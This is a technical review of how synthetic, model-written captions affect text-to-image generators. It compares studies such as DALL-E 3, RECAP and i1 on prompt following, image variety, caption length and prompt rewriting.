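The text encoder brings in knowledge from its own earlier training and gives related words similar vectors. A generator might draw something sensible for "Kawasaki" even if no caption contained the name, because its vector is close to those of other motorcycle makers, but the details could be wrong. A language model such as T5 has learned only from text, so it can't supply the shape of a particular motorcycle. CLIP's encoder also learned from images, so it may do better.

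A generator's limited capacity also affects what it learns from captions. Brack and colleagues trained copies of one small generator on the same million images with different captions. A perfect learner would produce the same overall mix of images from any of the caption sets, when averaged over all the captions in the set. In the experiments, the visual appeal of the images varied with the captions, and the copy trained on alt-text scored best on it. The researchers think a small network can't learn everything, so vague captions leave it to concentrate on the look of the images, while detailed ones push it towards matching words to things. The gender balance of the alt-text model's output also did not strictly follow the balance in its captions, so the formula is a poor guide to exact percentages for a network of this size.

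Networks also tend to learn from correct labels before they fit wrong ones, so stopping training early may avoid some of the errors. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction method based on this tendency. An ordinary diffusion model still got worse as more labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a version of FID that scores each class separately worsened from 10 with clean labels to 16 with 20% of them wrong and 79 with 80% wrong. These wrong labels were random, so no visual pattern connected them. If a captioner misnames every bird photographed from behind, the network can learn that error as easily as a true pattern, and stopping early would probably help less.

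Most developers train a generator further after the main run, often on a much smaller set of selected images or with rewards from a grader. This can change a default without changing any of the original captions, as in the balanced version of Stable Diffusion that Kim and colleagues tested. It also makes finished generators hard to compare. Stable Diffusion 3, trained on an equal mix of synthetic captions and original text, scored 0.47 for diversity in Rassin and colleagues' tests, against 0.64 for version 1.4, which learned from alt-text. Synthetic captions could explain the lower score, but the newer model is also larger and has a different design, and Rassin and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less diverse.

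## The measured gains in prompt following

OpenAI measured the effect of captions in a controlled experiment before it trained DALL-E 3.

### Three identical generators

Betker and colleagues trained three copies of one generator on the same images, at 256 by 256 pixels. The first copy used only the original captions, the second used 95% short synthetic captions, and the third used 95% dense synthetic ones, with original captions making up the rest. Training lasted 500,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about a billion images counting repeats. Each copy then generated 50,000 images from captions in an evaluation set, and the researchers averaged the CLIP scores.

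OpenAI scored each copy of the model twice. Against the original captions of the evaluation images, both copies trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the copy trained on original ones. Their lead was much larger against dense captions of the same images. OpenAI published these results only as curves, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The vertical axis spans 1.4 points (25.8 to 27.2) in the chart for original captions and 2.5 points (31.0 to 33.5) in the chart for dense captions.

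A CLIP score depends on the text as well as the generator. Even the copy trained on original captions gained about four points or more when the text was a dense caption, which is more than any gap between the three copies.

Betker and colleagues reasonably take the higher scores as a sign that dense captions fit their images better. No picture of a bathtub can match "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" very well. Reference captions like that lower every generator's score, so a real improvement in prompt following may look small.

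But dense references also favour the copies trained on synthetic captions, above all the dense one. It had practised on an enormous number of captions in exactly that style, while the copy trained on alt-text had probably seen few five-sentence descriptions. (OpenAI's researchers do not state outright that the dense captions also served as prompts in the second test, but it would make little sense to grade a generator on pendant lamps that nobody had asked it to draw.)

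Caption length is another problem, because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. The dense bathtub caption has 75 words and exceeds that limit once punctuation is counted, so the score would ignore the end of it. Aubin and colleagues found that the standard CLIP score agreed poorly with people's votes on long captions for this reason, so they relied on LongCLIP, which accepts 248 tokens.

The small gain is the more convincing of the two because the model trained on original captions came last even when the references were also original captions, which gave it the advantage of familiar text. Betker and colleagues conclude that synthetic captions have no downside.

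Other researchers got a less favourable result in experiments for *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators. They trained generators on CC12M, a public set of web images, with captions from either PaliGemma or Florence-2. When the prompts came from the original captions, training on original captions alone worked better than training on recaptions alone. Leaving out the original captions could do even more harm on two other test sets, GeoDE and ImageNet. Mixing the two kinds of caption improved both the variety of the images and how well they matched the prompts. The 5% of original captions in OpenAI's experiment may have been enough to prevent this problem, although that experiment also used different images and captioners.

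OpenAI also tested how large the synthetic share should be. It began training four generators with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% dense synthetic captions, but stopped the 65% model midway because it was far behind on every evaluation. Among the other three, a higher share always gave a higher CLIP score, even against original captions. Those scores ran from 29.1 to 29.8, about two points above those in the first experiment, although both charts are labelled as using original captions. Betker and colleagues do not explain the difference.

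The result may not count against the equal mix in Stable Diffusion 3. Stability AI chose that mix to preserve concepts its captioner did not know, and losing the names of a few thousand such concepts would hardly change a score averaged over 50,000 images.

### DALL-E 3 and its rivals

The finished DALL-E 3 led other generators by much more than the experiments would suggest. OpenAI compared it with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL on three sets of prompts: COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions; DrawBench, a set of prompts designed to be difficult; and T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a generator gives each object the right colour, shape or texture.

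| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CLIP score | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| T2I-CompBench, colours | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| T2I-CompBench, shapes | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| T2I-CompBench, textures | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

A version of GPT-4 that accepts images graded the DrawBench results. Its judgements were no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that specify a number of objects, so the researchers had people grade the results too. Raters also compared images for 170 prompts typical of real use. DALL-E 3 beat Midjourney 5.2 by 258 points for prompt following but only 43 for style on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. It led by 22 points for coherence, which raters judged on a set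 of COCO captions.

Better captions would explain why most of DALL-E 3's advantage was in prompt following, but other changes could also explain it. DALL-E 3 was a scaled-up version of the experimental generator, with a new image decoder that improved text and faces. GPT-4 had also expanded the prompts used to rate prompt following. Betker and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to test each improvement separately, so they warned against crediting the captions alone.

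### RECAP and its control

Segalis and colleagues ran a smaller experiment than OpenAI's but reported it more fully. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for another 250,000 steps on the 10 million photographs that PaLI had recaptioned. They also trained a control version on the same photographs for the same number of steps, but with the original alt-text. If the extra training or the choice of photographs caused the improvement, the control would improve too.

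Segalis and colleagues tested the results on COCO captions. An object detector checked whether each image contained the objects in the prompt, and another model counted them. For position, CLIP compared each image with the true prompt and with versions that had the wrong preposition, such as "under" in place of "in front of".

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID (lower is better) | Object accuracy | Position score | Counting error (lower is better) |
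|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.87 | 78.9 | 57.6 | 1.44 |
| Alt-text (control) | 17.53 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 1.47 |
| Short synthetic captions | 14.85 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 1.43 |
| Long synthetic captions | 15.61 | 84.6 | 63.3 | 1.32 |
| Equal mix of short and long | 14.84 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 1.32 |

The control hardly changed, so the new captions must have caused nearly all the improvement. The researchers also noticed that the generators handled relations between objects differently. Given the prompt "A pizza near a pineapple", the original Stable Diffusion put the pineapple on the pizza, since that is where pineapple usually is in photographs of pizza. The version trained on the new captions put it beside the pizza.

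The paper's fourth automatic measure of accuracy, which tests how well CLIP can match images to their prompts, is less useful. Recaptioning raised the score from 92.8 to 93.8, but real photographs scored only 83.5. Segalis and colleagues think the test favours Stable Diffusion because the model uses CLIP as its text encoder.

Human raters also picked out the images that followed the prompt strictly and had no major deformities. For 200 COCO prompts, with four images each, the success rate was 29.3% for the original generator, 33.4% for the control and 48.1% for the recaptioned version. The 64.3% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the original generator. The improvement over the control, which is the fairer comparison, is 44%. On DrawBench the three rates were 15.6%, 13.2% and 22.1%, so the recaptioned version still failed nearly four times out of five.

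The raters judged a version of RECAP with a million steps of further training, four times as many as the version in the table. Segalis and colleagues say the control had the same number of steps as RECAP, but they don't confirm this for the longer run. If the control stopped at 250,000, some of the difference in the human ratings would come from training time, though the automatic scores would not be affected.

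Short captions improved FID but did little for object accuracy or counting, while long captions helped most with objects, positions and numbers. Segalis and colleagues attribute the gain in FID to wording that was closer to the test prompts. They used CLIP embeddings to measure the distance between each set of training captions and COCO's captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.45 for alt-text, 0.24 for the long captions and 0.18 for the short ones, which matches the order of the FID scores.

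A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers trained only the text encoder, about 12% of the generator's weights, FID improved to 14.60, slightly better than when they trained everything, but object accuracy reached only 80.2. The encoder could apparently adapt to a new caption style without much changing what the generator had learned about the contents of pictures.

### Comparing captioners

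Three later studies used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, which suits this kind of experiment because it comes without captions. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on its standard set of 1.2 million photographs, first with captions such as "An image of golden retriever" and then with long captions from LLaVA. They tested the generators with GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.55 for one network and from 0.17 to 0.55 for the other.

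These are the largest gains in any of the studies, but category names are a very weak baseline. They contain only about a thousand different words, and ImageNet has no category for "person", though many of its photographs show people. A generator trained on category names learns no words for colour or position. Software that expanded the test prompts also helped the long-caption generators. Degeorge and colleagues do not make clear whether the other generators used it too, or whether it would have helped them.

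Alt-text is a better baseline. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* compared two copies of a 600-million-parameter generator, one trained on the original alt-text of a set of web images and the other on an equal mix of original and long synthetic captions. The copy trained on the mix scored higher on TIFA, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about each generated image.

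Nearly all developers now use synthetic captions, so the choice of captioner is a more practical question. Zeng and colleagues compared five captioners for i1, all from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2-VL 2B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Every captioner got the same instruction, and each generator trained for 500,000 steps, enough to use each of the 13.7 million photographs in ImageNet-22K about 19 times.

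The generators differed most on DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench, two benchmarks in which VLMs grade images made from detailed prompts. The generator trained on ImageNet-22K with captions from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the captioner the researchers eventually chose, scored 83.7 on DPG-Bench and 50.8 on PRISM-Bench. The same network scored 84.7 and 56.4 when they trained it on all 168 million images with captions from the same model. On a third benchmark, which tests long passages of text inside images, the ImageNet-22K version scored 0.007 out of 1. ImageNet-22K has few images with text in them, so the experiment could not show which captioner is best for teaching a generator to render text.

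The better sets of captions also tended to be longer. A more capable captioner may make fewer mistakes, but it may also write more, and this experiment does not separate the two effects. DPG-Bench prompts are long too (one printed in the paper has 77 words), so longer training captions would be closer to the test prompts even if they were no more accurate.

Aubin and colleagues got more complicated results from a similar experiment for MONET in May 2026. They captioned ImageNet with BLIP2, CogVLM2, Florence-2 and ShareGPT4V, then trained one generator on each set of captions and a fifth on an equal mix. They generated 50,000 test images from captions drawn equally from all four captioners. The generator trained on ShareGPT4V's long captions had the best FID, at 5.2. Those trained on CogVLM2 and Florence-2 captions both scored 7.3, and the one trained on BLIP2 captions scored 7.5. The generator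 trained on the mix had the worst score, at 8.0.

Aubin and colleagues nevertheless judged the mix more robust, because its images matched their prompts better on LongCLIP. They argue that a wordy captioner speeds up training but makes the generator worse at handling other styles of prompt. That may be true, but the test favoured the mix. Its generator was trained on all four styles, while each of the others was trained on only one, so three quarters of the prompts were in styles new to it. A fairer test would use prompts from a fifth captioner, or from people. FID ignores the prompts, so it can't measure how well the images match them.

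### Accuracy, length and familiar wording

The best evidence that recaptioning improves on alt-text comes from tests where the captioner had not written the prompts. RECAP passed such a test, which used human-written COCO captions and human judges. OpenAI's generators passed a weaker one that used original web captions. The reason recaptioning works is much less certain, because synthetic captions can differ from alt-text in three ways at once. They may be more accurate, are usually longer, and may be worded more like the test prompts.

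A lower rate of false statements is probably not the main reason model-written captions improve prompt following, at least for some captioners. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) checked the objects mentioned in captions for 1,000 images. About 19% of the objects in the original captions were not in the image, compared with 17% for LLaVA's captions and 20% for Share-Captioner's. But the original captions averaged 10 words, while the synthetic ones averaged 118 and 154. A generator trained on the longer captions therefore gets many more statements about each image, both true and false.

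Length can't be the whole explanation either. RECAP's short captions averaged six words, about half as many as the alt-text they replaced, and still improved FID and the position score. People rated these captions 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the alt-text, and the captions' wording was closer to COCO's, so the other two explanations remain possible.

Familiar wording in the test prompts can change which training captions come out ahead. In the *EvalGIM* experiments, original captions did best when the prompts resembled them. In OpenAI's tests, using GPT-4 to expand the DrawBench prompts into something like dense captions raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 points, but raised its two rivals' scores by no more than 4.2. A benchmark with long, descriptive prompts therefore tends to favour generators trained on long, descriptive captions, whether or not those captions are more accurate.

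Researchers could separate the effects of length, accuracy and style with fairly simple changes to these experiments. They could shorten the captions from all five Qwen models to the same length before training. If the ranking stayed the same, length would not be the cause. They could also make a fixed share of the statements in one set of captions false, which would change the accuracy but not the length or style.

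## Caption length and phrasing, and prompts that do not match them

A generator learns the form of its training captions as well as their content. Betker and colleagues note in the DALL-E 3 paper that if every training caption starts with a space, the generator will not work properly on prompts that start with a letter. They list other regularities that could go unnoticed in a captioner's output, such as letter case, a full stop at the end of every caption, a typical length, or always opening with "a" or "an".

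The three short captions printed in OpenAI's paper all start with "a", contain only lower-case letters and end with a full stop. The alt-text beside them is also in lower case, so OpenAI may have converted all its text to lower case. That would do no harm if the same software also converted users' prompts.

A habit that shows up in only some captions can be worse, because the generator also learns from its absence. The captioning instruction in *Lens* forbids phrases such as "no visible text", presumably because the captioner kept writing them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 images contain text and the captioner mentions it in 10 of them. If it also writes "no visible text" for 72 of the other 80 images, only 18 captions don't mention text at all, and 10 of those 18 images contain some. A user whose prompt doesn't mention text would then get unwanted lettering more than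 half the time. If the captioner never used the phrase, 90 captions would not mention text, and the share would fall to 11%.

OpenAI kept some original captions in the training mix partly to counter such habits, since people's writing varies in all these ways. These captions made up 5% of the data and did not solve the problem of length. Later in the same paper, Betker and colleagues explain that generators trained mostly on long captions adapt to them and give their best results only with highly descriptive prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that synthetic captions have no downside.

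They based that conclusion on CLIP scores, which compare one image with one text. Ten nearly identical pictures of a bathtub can score as well as ten different ones, so the test could not detect a loss of variety.

### One million images with different captions

The million-image experiment by Brack and colleagues could detect it. Each run started from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and made four passes through the same LAION images in the same order, about 2,000 steps in all. One run used the original alt-text, and three used dense captions, each from a different VLM: LLaVA-NeXT 7B, LLaVA-NeXT 34B and InternVL2 76B. The dense captions were up to 60 words long, so that they would fit Stable Diffusion's 77-token limit.

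The researchers collected more than 1,000 test prompts of under ten tokens, such as "A yellow book and a red vase." GPT-4o then wrote three longer versions of each, adding details such as an antique wooden table and golden embossing. Every generator made ten images per prompt, more than 40,000 in total. The researchers measured prompt following with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer for a given prompt. They measured visual appeal with an automatic aesthetics score and variety with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look.

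The generator trained on InternVL2's captions followed prompts best at every prompt length. On the shortest prompts, the two generators trained on LLaVA captions did worse than the one trained on alt-text, and worse than Stable Diffusion before the extra training. Brack and colleagues attribute InternVL2's better results to more accurate captions with fewer hallucinations. InternVL2 also kept to the requested caption length more reliably than the LLaVA models, which may have helped.

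The downside was in the aesthetics scores. Every run improved on the starting model's score, because the researchers had selected attractive images, but the alt-text run improved the most. Its lead over the InternVL2 run was widest on the shortest prompts, for which the InternVL2 run often produced similar images with the generic grey backgrounds mentioned earlier. The loss of variety also showed in the LPIPS scores.

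Brack and colleagues think the generator makes generic choices when prompts are short because such prompts lie outside its training distribution. If InternVL2 mentioned interesting backgrounds more often than plain ones, the generator may also have learned those choices from the captions, as in the example of the white kitchens.

### Which kinds of variety help

The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of InternVL2's captions while making them more varied. The simplest change was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a captioner choose less likely words more often. They chose a temperature of 1.5, at which a word with a 10% chance against a single alternative at temperature 1 would have about a 19% chance. Image quality and variety improved a little, with no loss of prompt following. The researchers read a sample of the captions and found no incorrect descriptions at temperatures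 below 1.7.

Varying caption length helped much more. The researchers trained generators on captions limited to 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, and another on captions of random length. The 5-word captions produced images about as attractive as those from alt-text, and the generator followed short prompts well but fell behind as prompts got longer. The 60-word captions gave the best or equal-best prompt following of the fixed lengths, but again made the images less attractive. Random lengths gave the best PickScore, closed much of the gap in aesthetics, especially on the shortest prompts, and reduced the loss of variety. Brack and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the length of training captions.

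Giving each image a new caption on every pass did not help further. It made the generated images slightly more attractive but weakened prompt following. The team found no benefit even when training on only 66,000 images, repeated 15 times. But Zeng and colleagues got modest gains on two of three benchmarks by storing five captions per image for i1, and the advantage grew when they used fewer images. Their runs were far longer. With 400,000 images, the generator would have trained on each one about 640 times, so it had more opportunity to overfit to a single caption.

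The least successful idea was to have InternVL2 write as different characters. Brack and colleagues invented 20, including a chef, a poet, a biologist and a child. The VLM first decided which characters suited an image, then described it as each of them would. The tour guide's caption for a photograph of a woman in an old street includes the phrase "explore this charming, historic alley". Training on these captions sharply reduced prompt following. Such captions have the variety of human writing, but many of their words describe things that aren't visible, which may be why the generator learns less from them.

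A second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, scores each image by a VLM's estimate of how likely it is to show what the prompt describes. The generator trained on alt-text scored 0.602, the one trained on 60-word captions scored 0.658, and the one trained on captions of random length scored 0.650. The generator trained on the characters' captions, which also varied in length, scored 0.631, still above alt-text. The advantage of random lengths in prompt following therefore depends on the benchmark, although they did not fall far behind on either one.

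GPT-4o wrote three quarters of the prompts in the main test, which probably favoured generators trained on another model's descriptions. The evidence about blandness doesn't have this problem because it comes from the short prompts that GPT-4o expanded, but it covers only one small generator. Brack and colleagues did not test whether a larger one would lose as much.

Some recent projects also mix caption lengths. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator trained on short, medium and long captions, sampled from whichever were available for each image. The short captions averaged about 21 tokens. In a sample of 5,792 images, a quarter lacked at least one of the three lengths, so the mix a generator trains on may differ from the one its developers planned.

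### Short prompts and long captions in i1

Zeng and colleagues found that length had a much larger effect. Early versions of i1, which they had trained only on long captions, did well on benchmarks with long prompts but badly on GenEval, whose prompts are short. To find out why, they captioned ImageNet-22K a second time with the instruction "Describe the image using one short sentence", then trained generators on different mixes of the two sets of captions. They tested each generator on the original GenEval prompts, on the same prompts repeated several times in a row, and on versions that a small language model, Qwen3-4B, had expanded into paragraphs.

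| GenEval prompts | Trained on 0% long captions | 20% long | 40% long | 60% long | 80% long | 100% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Repeated 4 times | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Repeated 12 times | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Repeated 20 times | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Rewritten | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

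Writing "a purple wine glass and a black apple" 12 times adds no information about the picture, yet it raised the score of the generator trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. That generator must have learned a good deal about objects and colours that it could not use when the prompt was short. With 12 repeats, the score of the generator trained only on short captions fell from 0.47 to 0.34. Four repeats helped every generator, including that one, so matching the prompt's length to the training captions can't be the whole explanation.

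Zeng and colleagues conclude that training only on long captions and rewriting short prompts works best. This combination scored 0.73, compared with 0.60 for short captions with rewritten prompts. But a generator trained on a mix with 60% long captions also scored 0.73 on rewritten prompts, and it scored more than twice as high as the long-only generator on the original short prompts. This suggests that a developer could include a good number of short captions without lowering the score on rewritten prompts. The best proportion is still uncertain, because the experiment used one dataset and one benchmark, and differences of a few hundredths may be chance.

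Long captions ruined i1's response to short prompts, but Brack and colleagues saw no such collapse. This is most likely because their generators began as Stable Diffusion 1.1, which had already learned to handle short text from a huge amount of alt-text, and the extra training was brief. The i1 generators were trained from scratch, with short captions only if the mix included them. The tests also differ, because PickScore, unlike GenEval, partly reflects how much people would like the picture.

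### Short prompts in finished generators

Recent generators seem to produce a narrower range of images from very short prompts. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each one they made 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet categories, using only the category names as prompts, then trained a classifier on the images and tested it on real photographs. Classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to do worse, even though those generators scored higher on GenEval. In a similar test of object detectors, those trained on real photographs scored 20.2, compared with 11.9 for those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 for FLUX.1-dev and 3.1 for Qwen-Image.

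Detailed prompts recovered much of the lost range. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano describe real photographs in two or three sentences and used those descriptions as prompts. The generated images then covered more of the variety in the real ones, and the classifiers improved. The test favored detailed prompts, as the researchers acknowledge, because the descriptions carried over the variety of the photographs. Someone starting from the word "dog" has no such photographs to describe. Detailed prompts did little for fine texture, which remained a weakness of the newer generators.

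Dense training captions would produce this pattern, but newer generators also differ from older ones in many other ways, including size and training data. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured how evenly generators vary features such as colour and material when the prompt doesn't specify them, and how well they draw those features on request. As generators grew from 1.5 billion to 8.1 billion parameters, they got better at drawing what the prompt specified but varied unspecified features less. For one generator with known training data, the variety in unspecified features correlated at 0.85 with the variety in its training images. A large network trained on a narrow selection of attractive pictures might therefore produce bland images whatever its captions.

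### Prompt rewriting

A developer can change the prompts to match the training captions instead of changing the captions. In prompt rewriting, a language model expands the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this for DALL-E 3, instructing it to make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive" and keep the result between 15 and 80 words. One example in the instruction expands "a man holding a sword" into a description of a pale figure with long white hair who stands in a dark forest, holding up a sword that glows blue.

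Rewriting can also fix prompts that a generator would handle badly. GPT-4 turned one DrawBench prompt, a badly misspelled definition of a boat, into a readable description of a small vessel on a lake. For "a bird scaring a scarecrow", it described a large bird swooping towards a scarecrow that appears to tremble, which makes it much clearer who is frightened. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another generator, gives the example of a user who asks the generator to "add a title" without supplying the words. A language model is better at choosing those words than an image generator is.

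The drawback is that a second model now chooses the details the user left open. For example, the full instruction for i1's rewriter has the language model expand short prompts to 75–150 words by "hallucinating" textures, materials and lighting. It also calls for an uncluttered, neutral or out-of-focus background and clear gaps between objects, so that object detectors can tell the objects apart.

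Zeng and colleagues give the language model 20 example rewrites to imitate. In one, "A red cake" becomes a round, three-tiered cake on a polished silver stand against a neutral grey background. Brack and colleagues considered grey backgrounds a defect of training on dense captions, but this rewrite adds one. In another example, the small lion in "A small lion and a big horse" becomes a figurine. In a third, the original prompt has Dumbo flying through a moonlit forest. The rewrite describes a small grey elephant with massive ears but omits the name, so the user loses the benefit of anything the generator has learned about Dumbo's appearance.

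Benchmarks for prompt following mostly miss these changes. GPT-4 graded DALL-E 3's images on DrawBench under instructions to ignore any objects that the prompt didn't mention. Adding an elderly raccoon across the table from a frog playing dominoes, as in another of OpenAI's examples, would not lower the score under that rule. DALL-E 3's 10.6-point gain from rewriting therefore shows that more of the requested content appeared, but not whether users wanted the additions.

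Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran an experiment where additions did count. In December 2023, they showed each participant a target image and asked for at least ten attempts to reproduce it, with a bonus for the closest matches. They randomly assigned the 1,893 people in the analysis to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt (the default for developers using OpenAI's model), or to DALL-E 3 with that rewriting mostly suppressed. They measured success by the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the generated image and the target.

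People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting beat those using DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on this measure. With rewriting, the lead was only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

The task was about as unfavourable to rewriting as possible, because participants knew exactly what they wanted and any invented detail made the match worse. Someone who types "a frog playing dominoes" for fun may be delighted by an invented detail like the raccoon. The experiment also found that people could do some of the rewriter's job themselves. Participants using DALL-E 3 without rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2, although nobody had told them which model they had. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts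 through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from how people had adapted their prompts to the newer model.

According to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, many rewriters produce overlong prompts with redundant or hallucinated details that drift from what the user meant. Its own rewriter is supposed to clarify the request and add only what is needed. At worst, the report says, it leaves the user's intent unchanged.

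Rewriting prompts has mixed effects on the variety of images. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that the images from a single prompt become more alike as the prompt gets longer. This makes sense, because a prompt for a three-tiered cake on a silver stand rules out most other cakes. Expanding the same prompt in several ways gives more variety. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models wrote four varied versions of each prompt, and the resulting images differed more than those from the original prompt, especially with older generators. The gains may be modest, however. In *DiverseVAR* (2025), rewriting kept image quality high but added much less variety than a method that changes how the generator works.

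### Captioner fingerprints

Zeng and colleagues rewrote the prompts for their length experiment with Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the same family of models as their captioner. Rewritten prompts scored 0.73 and repeated ones 0.49. The rewritten prompts may have scored higher because they were long and detailed, or partly because they were worded like the training captions. The experiment does not separate the effect of wording from that of detail.

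Captioners have recognisable styles. Tao and colleagues' classifier could identify the author of a caption more than 99% of the time. To test whether the style carries over into images, they prompted image generators with the captions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o had written for the same 10,000 pictures, then trained a second classifier to identify the captioner from the generated image. Its best accuracy was 49.85%, on images from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In earlier work, the same type of classifier had reached 76.7% when telling apart collections of real photographs.

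People showed a similar gap. After studying 50 examples, volunteers identified the captioner 78% of the time from the text and 42% from the image.

With three options, the classifier was right half the time on images, which is above the one-third expected by chance, though Tao and colleagues call it barely better than chance. Some of what it detected was probably content, because a captioner that mentions more objects, or different ones, will lead to different pictures however it phrases them. When the researchers reduced each caption to keywords, which removed most of the style, the classifier still reached 43% on the resulting images.

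Most of the differences between captioners do not show up in the generated images. Tao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the captioner from the output of two text encoders, and the classifiers were right 99.7% of the time with T5 and 94.1% with CLIP. The generators therefore received the information but did not use much of it. A language model ranked Gemini's captions the most detailed of the three sets in 84% of cases, yet the images made from each set had similar amounts of detail. In one published example, the caption describes a high-angle view but the generated image is at eye level. CLIP's 77-token limit may be part of the reason for the older Stable Diffusion models, since many of the captions were far longer.

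Tao and colleagues used the captions only as prompts for generators already trained on other captions, so none of this tests what happens when a generator trains on a captioner's text. A generator might fail to respond to "slightly low angle" because the phrase was rare in its training captions or paired with the wrong images. One trained on millions of Gemini's captions could learn to respond to the phrase, and might then depend on it.

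Zeng and colleagues trained five generators to compare captioners. These would allow a more direct test, since they differ only in their training captions. Researchers could give all five the same prompts and train a classifier to tell their images apart. If the classifier did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, the choice of captioner must have affected the images. Finding out whether style, length or accuracy caused the effect would take further experiments that vary one of the three and keep the other two the same.

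## What captioners leave out

A prompt can control a feature of an image only if the training captions describe that feature. Suppose a collection has 900 photographs of open umbrellas and 100 of closed ones, and the captioner never mentions the difference. The word "umbrella" fits both kinds, so the generator draws nine open umbrellas for every closed one. Asking for "a closed umbrella" may not help much, because no caption of a closed umbrella included the word "closed". The generator might carry something over from closed doors and closed books, but it learned nothing about the phrase from the 100 photographs of closed umbrellas.

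The evidence that gaps in captions cause a generator's failures is fairly good for spatial relations but mostly circumstantial for names, negation and exact counts.

### How much a caption mentions

The wording of the instruction strongly affects how much a captioner mentions. Oh, Park and colleagues gave the VLM Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same images with two different instructions in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026). One was a plain request for a detailed, descriptive caption. The other told the VLM to write the way a user writes a prompt, starting with the main subject and moving through the scene to the camera framing. A larger Qwen model then split the first 64 words of each caption into separate claims, and two VLMs checked every claim against the image.

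On about 4,500 web images, the Qwen judge accepted an average of 11.0 claims per caption with the plain instruction and 14.6 with the prompt-like one. The share of unsupported claims rose only slightly, from 2.2% to 3.0%. But the plain captions were much longer, at about 328 words compared with 187, and may have covered the missing details after the 64-word cutoff. The comparison therefore measures how dense the detail is in the captions. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that measuring omissions would require starting with a list of what is in the image.

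A detail late in a caption may still be lost. More than 99.8% of the prompt-like captions exceed CLIP's 77-token limit, so a generator that relies on CLIP alone would miss the end of nearly all of them.

Captioners can miss small objects because software shrinks the image first. In *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs including one that works at only 224 by 224 pixels. To recover lost objects, they had GPT-4o read the caption and suggest what else was likely to be in the scene, such as a lamp or books near a table and chair. Three object detectors searched the original image for these objects, and the VLM described a close-up of each new one they found. The method only searches for objects that GPT-4o suggests, so it could still miss an unexpected one, such as an octopus on the table. Lee and colleagues evaluated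 the captions but not their effect on an image generator.

### Where things are

Betker and colleagues blame the captioner for DALL-E 3's trouble with prompts that use phrases like "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". One failure they published came from a prompt for a park with a golden retriever on the left and a tabby cat on the right. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report testing it by correcting the captions and retraining the generator.

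Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, came closer to a direct test. They first counted spatial words in existing captions and found few. "Left" appeared in 0.27% of the LAION captions they examined and "behind" in 0.11%. The words were also rare in COCO's captions, which people wrote specifically to describe the images, at 0.16% and 1.09%.

They then used LLaVA-1.5-13B to recaption about six million images from four datasets. They instructed the model to write two sentences on the spatial relationships in the image and the relative sizes of objects, and suggested words such as "left/right" and "above/below". In the resulting dataset, SPRIGHT, "left" appears in 24% of the captions for LAION images and "behind" in 16%. The team reports roughly three spatial phrases per caption, but more than a third of these are the words "small" and "large", which describe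 size, not position.

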